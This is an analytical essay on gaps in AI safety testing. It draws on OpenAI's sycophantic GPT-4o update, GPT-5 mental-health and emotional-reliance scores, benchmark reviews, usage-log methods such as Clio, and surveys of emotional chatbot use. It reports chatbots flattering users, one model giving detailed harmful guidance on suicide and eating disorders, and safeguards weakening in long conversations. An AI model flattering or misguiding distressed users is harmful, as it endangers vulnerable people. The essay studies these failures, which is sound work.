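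The previous version had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the one OpenAI had just gone back to. An A/B test compares a new model with the current one, so it is bad at revealing faults that both share.

In the same post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It said this "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. Some of its staff had seen the problem coming. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Around 2020, people were forming attachments to Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Krueger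 tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance.

Still, the April episode is only partly a failure of stated-purpose testing. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Flattery also spoils ordinary uses, such as asking for honest comments on a cover letter. OpenAI could have written the missing test from its own documents without reading any conversations. Personal conversations made leaving it out riskier, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is much more dangerous to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication than to someone who wants comments on a cover letter.

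### Retesting GPT-5

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model, where lower is better. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had reliable benchmarks for emotional dependency and mental distress. According to the report, it was still working on these, and both problems were hard to measure partly because such conversations seemed rare.

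The new tests appeared in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). One set covers emotional reliance. The other, labelled "mental health", covers only users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both sets on the version of GPT-5 from 15 August and on an update from 3 October, which it had developed with help from more than 170 clinicians. Each score is the share of replies that a grading model did not mark as breaking OpenAI's policies. The first two rows below show the new sets, and the others show a selection from eleven older categories.

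| Category | August version | October update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Sexual: exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +0.125 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +0.059 |
| Harassment: threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | +0.053 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |

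In August, the eleven older categories scored between 0.653 and 0.933. By October, ten had risen and extremism had fallen slightly, for an average gain of about 0.05. The two new categories gained 0.65 and 0.47. A developer with only the older list would have seen a decent score on self-harm and might reasonably have assumed that the model responded well to people in distress.

The scores show that the August model had serious faults that the older categories did not reveal, but its 73% failure rate on the delusions set does not apply to real conversations. OpenAI built the new sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The older categories also consist of hard cases, but nobody has matched their difficulty to the new ones. So the scores of 0.273 for delusions and 0.874 for self-harm do not mean that GPT-5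 was several times worse with delusions.

The October scores need a similar discount. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. Part of the gain is therefore a gain on a known target. OpenAI's estimates for real traffic give some idea of how large a part. On the test sets, the share of failing replies fell by

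$$1 - \frac{1-0.926}{1-0.273} \approx 90\%$$

for mental health, and by about 95% for emotional reliance. In recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guides became 65% and about 80% less common. The two measures don't use quite the same rule, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a real improvement that was smaller outside the tests.

Those traffic estimates still depend on OpenAI's own guides. Outside clinicians, who provide a partly separate check, found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance, though they compared the October model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the automated grader's score of 0.976 seems more precise than expert judgment on these replies can support.

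OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) lists the August version of GPT-5 at 0.251 on mental health and 0.688 on emotional reliance, the latter up from 0.507 sixteen days earlier. An old model is unlikely to have improved that much in that time, so OpenAI had presumably changed the test, as it had said it might. Scores from different reports are therefore a poor guide to progress, and only models in the same report can be compared with much confidence.

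GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October update in that report, with 0.883 against 0.944 on mental health and 0.945 against 0.986 on emotional reliance. Early measurements on live traffic also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but a slight improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating. That decision was debatable, but the company made it knowing that the model might be worse in these areas. It had no such warning when it released GPT-5 in August.

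### Published safety benchmarks

These are one company's internal tests, but published benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most cover only known risks. In 143 of them, the tester sends isolated single messages. In 166, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, and 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Only 72 specify which risks they leave out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative, not exact.

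A gap in one benchmark isn't necessarily a fault. A test of whether models can be tricked into giving weapon recipes doesn't have to cover loneliness. Gaps become a problem when nearly all the benchmarks share them and people take good scores as evidence that a model is safe. The review also counts each benchmark once, so a little-used test from a workshop paper has the same weight as one that every major developer runs.

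To show an alternative, Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on mental health among American teenagers. They took the frequency of each problem from a survey of young people, and wrote prompts in which the user states the problem outright, hints at it, hides it in role-play or reveals it over several messages. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic both fell below the standard 12.5% of the time, so a pass rate alone would have shown no difference between them. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on an assumed number of conversations per month.

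Flaws in published benchmarks matter more if developers use those benchmarks to make decisions. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report hour-long interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five people who had built safety benchmarks. The participants who worked in industry said that they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems and relied instead on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it, and another had never found out whether anyone was using his.

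Five interviews can prove very little about an industry, and only four of the participants worked in industry at the time. Even if only 47% of the industry followed a practice, four people drawn from it at random would all describe that practice about one time in twenty ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). The sample was not random either, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people describing their own work may want to appear competent.

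OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Its October addendum includes scores based on StrongReject, a published academic test of whether attackers can talk a model out of its refusals. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had replaced it with a harder test derived from its own red-teaming, a change that fits the interviews better. The interviews still establish that some developers test mainly with private material, so a review of published benchmarks can't show how well those developers test.

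Private tests can miss problems too. In April 2025 OpenAI released the sycophantic update despite having internal evaluations, expert testers and live users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. According to the report, part of the difficulty is that AI is used in so many ways that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every failure.

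### Which misses usage evidence could have caught

The tests above failed in four ways: they left out a category, were designed for the wrong user, used conversations that were too short, or measured success by the wrong signal. Evidence of actual use would have helped with each, but to different degrees.

Evidence of actual use would have helped most in identifying missing categories. In March 2025, five months before GPT-5 came out, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were evidence of how people were using ChatGPT, and they pointed towards both of the test sets that OpenAI lacked in August. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations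 and child exploitation, and not for psychological distress. Searching logs against a list drawn up in advance, like testing against one, misses categories that aren't on the list. To find new categories, somebody has to read conversations without deciding beforehand what is in them.

Logs help less when a test assumes the wrong user. Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. They collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model grade its safety on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a client's profile. With the profile, the score for the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and stayed the same or rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability.

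This grading may penalize a model for failing to use facts it never had, so in a second experiment the researchers added up to five facts about the client to the prompt. They chose either facts that users said they would be likely to mention or facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The study is exploratory, and the researchers did not formally check the grading model against human experts. The grading model may also become stricter for no good reason when it reads a long list of someone's misfortunes. But if the result holds, a developer could test its model on real messages and still overrate it, because users often leave out the facts that make advice dangerous.

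Conversation length is much easier to observe. Any developer with logs can see how long people talk, and could have noticed that single-message tests did not resemble long conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and has since changed its tests to address this. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The grader now checks every reply instead of only the final one, because a bad reply in the middle can do harm even if the model recovers by the end.

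Even a long conversation may not contain enough context to show that a request is dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show signs of danger in one conversation and make a related, innocent-looking request in another. A developer that samples logs one conversation at a time would miss this pattern, however many it read. OpenAI now tests such sequences and, in rare, high-risk cases, gives the model brief notes about earlier warning signs. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes improved OpenAI's measure of safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, as well as separate tests of emotional reliance for users under 18.

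OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o is an awkward case for anyone who favours usage evidence, because OpenAI had plenty of it but relied on the wrong signal of success. Ratings from real users helped to make the model sycophantic, and an A/B test on real users helped to get it released. A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial statement about the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

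With GPT-5, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests for sycophancy, instead of relying on whether people liked them. The share of sycophantic replies was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying ones. A similar check of users' conversations in April might well have caught the sycophancy before the full release. But neither a thumbs-up nor a grader's label records whether the person took the advice or how it turned out.

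## What usage logs show and how they are measured

A developer can look for uses it never thought to test in the conversations it already holds, but there are too many for anyone to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Reading them would also seriously invade users' privacy, since people type things there that they have told no one else. So companies have a language model process the conversations and let researchers see only the totals.

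A model can sort each message into categories that researchers wrote beforehand, which gives figures they can compare from month to month. Alternatively, software can group similar conversations, and a model can then name the groups. Grouping is better for finding uses that are missing from the researchers' categories.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to group conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). For each conversation in a sample, a model generates an answer to a question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out names and other private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places a set number of centre points among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to its nearest centre. It moves each centre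 to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, then reassigns the conversations, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. Staff can then browse the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

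Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is hardly an obstacle. In a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Clio also found groups of people who wanted their dreams interpreted or wanted Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for elderly people, a use that a safety team listing uses in advance could easily have left out.

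To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because a model wrote each chat to fit its topic, whereas real users stray from their topics.

The question an analyst starts with probably matters more than the accuracy score. The invented user from earlier feels they have worn their friends out and asks for a plan for getting through the evenings alone. If the question is what task the user wants done, the answer is an evening schedule, and Clio will group the conversation with other requests for schedules, with the loneliness already left out at the first step. The analyst could ask about the user's emotional state instead, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

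Rare uses can disappear too, because Clio discards groups below a minimum size. Clio has no single minimum for every purpose, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a critique of its privacy protections, gives 50 chats as an example. With that minimum, a use that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear in about ten conversations in a run of 100,000, and Clio would discard them. In a run of 500,000 it would appear in about fifty, which is enough only if k-means puts nearly all of them in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

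When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. With these settings, it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules. The same settings could presumably find a small group of people in distress, but they would intrude on those people's privacy much more than the usual settings do.

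### How well the privacy measures work

Clio protects privacy with a series of imperfect filters. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. They concede that the filters could all fail at the same time, and that they cannot guarantee privacy mathematically because the output is free text.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, do offer one. They work at Google Research, and their system uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what a company publishes. In its basic form, a procedure $M$ has this property if

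$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

for every set of possible results $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the published result would have been almost as likely if that person had never used the chatbot, so nobody can learn much about them from it.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to counts. Noise of about ten in either direction makes no difference to a count of 20,000 conversations, but it makes a count of 12 useless. The noise therefore most distorts the counts of rare uses, which are often the ones a safety tester cares about. Liu and colleagues group conversations with a differentially private method and describe each group through keywords. In their tests, this method resisted privacy attacks better than a pipeline modelled on Clio and still produced meaningful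 summaries.

Removing names alone is a much weaker protection. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message flagged as stating the person's demographic details, then asked a model to infer those details from the rest. The model did well on country and gender (scores of 0.86 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect) and less well on age bracket (0.51). This risk matters most for scrubbed logs that a company keeps or shares, since an analyst using Clio normally sees summaries of groups and never a whole history.

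No member of Chatterji's team saw the content of any message, but this applies only to the study. *OpenAI Reportedly Pays Contractors $50+ an Hour to Review ChatGPT Chats* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes leaked materials suggesting that contractors review some ChatGPT conversations.

### How much use is therapy or companionship

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025, and picked one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and a model sorted each message by topic, using part of the preceding conversation as context. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involved games and role play.

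These shares are small, but people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be roughly 50 million a day.

The 1.9% may also be too low as an estimate of therapy-like use. The classifier gives each message one topic, so a question about sleeping through anxiety could end up under health advice, and a request for help with a text to an ex-husband could end up under writing. Taking one message per conversation is a problem too, because a three-hour conversation in the middle of the night may count no more than a request for a synonym. (The reweighting that Chatterji and colleagues describe corrects for a sampling rate that changed over time, and apparently not for length.)

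A widely quoted ranking from 2025 put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues point out that its author collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People post more often about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that edited an email, so the ranking is better evidence of which uses people find memorable than of which are most common.

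Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from the free and Pro plans, from 6 to 18 April 2025. The researchers removed conversations meant to produce content, such as stories and cover letters. Claude then checked the rest against six categories: counselling or psychotherapy, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Companionship meant seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from Claude or a character it was playing. The researchers also excluded roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user.

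That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, which Anthropic calls "affective". Most were interpersonal advice or coaching. Longer counselling and coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, though people had not started them for that reason.

The definition leaves out a lot that a safety tester would want. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes asking Claude separately whether conversations were emotionally important to the user. Of those that were, 14% fell into none of the six categories, and many of these were requests for medical information. The researchers had deliberately excluded such requests as information-seeking. That is reasonable in a study of companionship, but a developer shouldn't use the 2.9% as the share of conversations in which a frightened person needs a careful answer.

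In Anthropic's small accuracy check, three people labelled 100 conversations, and Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. If Claude wrongly placed 1% of ordinary conversations in one of the six categories, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 2.9%. At that error rate, a random sample of 100 ordinary conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no such mistakes.

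Researchers outside the companies have found a higher figure. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 65,689 American adults shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. When a model chose one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28, health accounted for 10.2%. When a classifier checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Emotional support made up about a fifth of that, or roughly 4.4% of all conversations. The participants volunteered and may use ChatGPT more than most people or have less to hide.

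| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on games and role play | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Affective conversations of all six kinds | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with companionship or roleplay | under 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with romantic or sexual roleplay | under 0.1% |
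| Rutgers University | Conversations seeking emotional support | about 4.4% |

The figures disagree less than they seem to, because they are based on different definitions. Broader definitions give larger shares. For example, a later Anthropic study found that about 6% of Claude conversations sought personal advice, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Narrowly defined, companionship is probably well under 1% of conversations on a general assistant.

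None of these shares measures how heavily any one person relies on a chatbot. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, strongly emotional use was limited to a small group even among heavy users. Anthropic's sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so the total did not come from a few enthusiasts. But a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations, so it can't show how many enthusiasts there are.

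### How use has changed since

OpenAI now publishes regular usage figures under the name Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the February 2026 release drew on 100,000 conversations. The October release covers a million consumer messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) went through the October release's 24 files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

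Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2% over that period. Technical help, which includes programming and maths, fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Practical guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and has been the largest topic since March 2025. The share of messages from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. A test suite that used the July 2024 weights would count technical help about three times as heavily as it should.

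OpenAI's Signals uses the same classification prompts as Chatterji and colleagues, but their figures differ slightly. Chatterji and colleagues classified 47% of messages as work in June 2024, and Signals reports 51.6% for July. The samples differ because Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas the earlier study excluded users who said they were under 18. The model applying the prompts may also have changed. A gap of four or five points between releases is therefore weak evidence that people's behaviour has changed, but the long decline in work's share of messages within Signals is too large for these differences to explain.

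### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of three serious problems.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI executive Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post from about the same time, that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT. If that is the weekly count, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are signs in text, not diagnoses. One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows shouldn't be added together.

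In the suicide row, the two columns use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The definitions do match for psychosis and mania, which allows a rough calculation. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If 0.07% of users produced 0.01% of messages, each of them sent about

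$$26 \times \frac{0.01}{0.07} \approx 4$$

messages with such signs in a week. (Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the answer could be anywhere from two to six.)

So the evidence about any one person is limited, and a tester who samples messages at random will find very little of it. A million random messages would contain about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and dividing those by language, age or severity would leave even fewer in each group.

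The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning also depends on the period measured. The weekly figure of 0.15% would stay the same over a year if the same people showed these signs every week, but would approach 8% if they were different people each week. The yearly share must be somewhere between the two, and OpenAI has the records to calculate it, but its announcement covered only a single week.

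### False alarms

When a condition is rare, a classifier's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 0.07% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity here are invented, and the specificity is generous.

Out of a million users, 700 have the signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, which is about 999 people. Altogether it flags 1,629 people, or about 0.16% of users, which is more than twice the true share. The proportion who are real cases is

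$$\frac{630}{630 + 999} \approx 39\%.$$

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for rare diseases. But it did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for false alarms.

A correction is simple if the developer knows its error rates. When a classifier flags a share $f$ of users, the true share is

$$\frac{f - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

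In the example, this turns 0.163% back into 0.07%. The result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flags, the estimated true share would be 0.014% if the specificity were 99.85% instead of 99.9%, and about 0.13% if it were 99.95%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity changes the estimate about ninefold.

A developer would have to check about 100,000 ordinary conversations to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. Having clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations and record how many are real cases takes much less work. But the clinicians would be reading some of the most private conversations on the service, and they would still learn nothing about the cases the classifier missed.

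Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for résumé help, probably because résumés contain many personal details. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A suicide classifier might wrongly flag novelists, worried parents or nurses revising for an exam.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flags. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need does very little harm, but alerting their family would do much more. If a tester turned the flagged conversations in this example straight into a test set, six in ten would be about something else. The underlying problem would still be large even if OpenAI's suicide estimate were five times too high, because the true figure would be about 240,000 people a week.

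### Uses that logs miss

Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and all messages from users who had opted out of sharing data for training, gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had accounts that were banned or deactivated. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but all of them could hide the conversations safety testers most need. Adam Raine was 16, so the study would have excluded his messages if his account gave his real age. People may also delete conversations they are ashamed of.

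Opt-outs alone probably do not change the overall findings. Suppose a fifth of users opt out and are three times as likely as others to discuss relationships and personal matters. The true share would then be about 2.7% instead of the measured 1.9%. Excluding minors is harder to dismiss, because they may use chatbots quite differently and a sample of adults cannot show how.

A company's logs also cover only its own product. A person may use ChatGPT for work, Claude for code and a companion app in the evenings, and look like a fairly ordinary customer to each company. Counting all chatbots, about 1 in 6 American adults report using one for mental health information, according to a KFF figure cited in Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health*.

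Refusals distort usage logs. Anthropic says romantic and sexual roleplay is rare on Claude partly because the company trains Claude to discourage it. People who want it learn to go elsewhere. The low share therefore reflects Anthropic's policy as well as its users' wishes, and it could rise quickly if a new model became more willing. A test suite weighted by the old logs would then give this use almost no weight, even though it needed more. Logs also understate demand for subjects that people avoid because they don't trust the company with them.

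Usage logs also don't show what happens after a chat. Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three and last three messages in supportive conversations and found that people usually ended slightly more positive than they began. It called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring", but warned that it had measured only what people wrote in single conversations, and that people may simply describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later.

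The classifier's instructions are another reason for caution. Claude had to rate the tone of the language and ignore the subject, and one example it was told to treat as positive was "I feel such peace thinking about death". That rule makes sense for measuring tone, but a user who became calm after deciding to die would count as an improvement, and the log would not record whether they got help in time.

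### How much companies publish

Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "remarkably little public data" about how people use AI models. They attributed this to privacy concerns, the distress that reading conversations could cause reviewers, the volume of data and the fear of helping competitors. The fear of helping competitors applies only to publishing, since a company can study its users thoroughly without releasing the results.

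OpenAI has improved on this considerably, mainly in its data on work. Its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, so an economist can now study how people use ChatGPT to prepare teaching materials or analyse business data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) adds breakdowns by topic, region, age and the typical gender of users' first names. The classifier uses 23 labels, but the files group these into seven topics, one of which combines health questions with tutoring and how-to advice. None of the breakdowns Rijo lists counts users in distress.

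The public figures on distress are the six percentages OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI called them initial estimates that "may change materially" and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. *Urania*, from Google Research, presents a useful method for reporting on chatbot use while protecting users' privacy, but it is not a usage report.

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing the instructions their classifiers followed in the broad usage studies, which lets outsiders dispute the definitions. But outsiders can't check how well the classifiers applied those definitions to private conversations. Chatterji and colleagues had to validate their classifiers on public conversations instead. The Clio paper reports that two public collections, including WildChat, differed markedly from Claude's traffic, so a classifier that works on public chats may do worse on private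 ones.

A company could make its usage statistics much more useful without exposing anyone. It could publish its classifiers' error rates on flagged conversations, count distressed users over a month and a year as well as a week, and report how many people it excludes. It already needs most of these figures to interpret its own estimates.

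## What population surveys add to usage logs

Researchers outside AI companies can learn a lot about chatbot use by asking people. The best method is a probability survey, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Researchers usually choose the sample by drawing home addresses at random. They then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Unlike usage logs, these surveys include people who don't use chatbots.

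### Adults

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. Pew showed chatbot users a list of purposes and asked whether they "ever" used a chatbot for each. Among users, 20% said they did for emotional support or advice, 8% for companionship and 42% for medical advice. About half of adults use a chatbot, so these figures are equivalent to 10%, 4% and 20% of all adults. Much of the apparent disagreement between polls comes from whether they report percentages of chatbot users or of all adults.

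The British figures look higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included a survey of 2,028 people in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly one in ten did so weekly, and 4% did so daily, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. "Social interaction" is a much looser description than Pew's and could include idle chat. General-purpose assistants were the most common choice, while the figure for bots designed as friends or romantic partners was only 5%, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*.

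Health questions produce a similar spread. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked 3,488 American adults in June about eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, and 34% chose at least one. In Pew's February survey, 20% said yes to "medical advice". Use may have grown between the surveys, but someone who pastes in a cholesterol result may also not think of the reply as medical advice. Other polls fall in between. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, and The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites about 3 in 10 from the health research organisation KFF. Frequent use is much rarer. In another Pew survey, described by Healthcare Dive, 7% turned to AI for health information often.

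### Young people

Estimates for young people vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of teenagers. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also covers young adults. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a charity concerned with children and media, covers children from age nine. The highest figure comes from an earlier report for the same charity, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025).

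| Survey | Sample | Use | Share who had ever done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, Sept–Oct 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, Nov 2025 | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, about 32% of everyone |
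| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Using "AI companions" | 72% |

The 72% figure is the most likely to mislead. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) describes it as the share of teenagers who use AI for companionship, but also gives the survey's definition of a companion: "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". That definition included ChatGPT. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) gives a better figure for companionship from the same survey.

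The RAND figures also need care, because McBain's team presents 19.2% as a rise of almost half from its previous survey. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, had found 13.1%. But 65.5% of those earlier users sought advice at least monthly, which is 8.6% of all respondents. In the later survey 42.8% did, or 8.2% of respondents. Regular use therefore hardly changed, and the growth was among people who rarely do it. The wording and the panels also differed slightly. (The later paper dates the first survey to 2024, while the first paper says February and March 2025.)

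### What people can report about themselves

Pew asked about seven chatbots by name. Only 49% of adults use any chatbot, but the shares who use each one add up to 116%, so chatbot users use more than two on average. Each company's logs therefore record only part of the average user's chatbot use.

Surveys can also reach users whom a product's terms exclude. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot of some kind, and 29% of AI users in that age group had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. A ten-year-old who gave a false birth year would appear in the developer's records as a teenager or an adult.

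In a survey, researchers can ask everyone the same questions about their mental health, including people who never mention it to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Neither RAND survey included questions about diagnosed illness, which is distinct from distress, but a survey could.

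Survey respondents can also explain why they ask a chatbot. In the June Pew survey, 22% of adults said they used one for health information because it cost little or nothing, 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In Gallup's survey, among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did so because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not pay for one.

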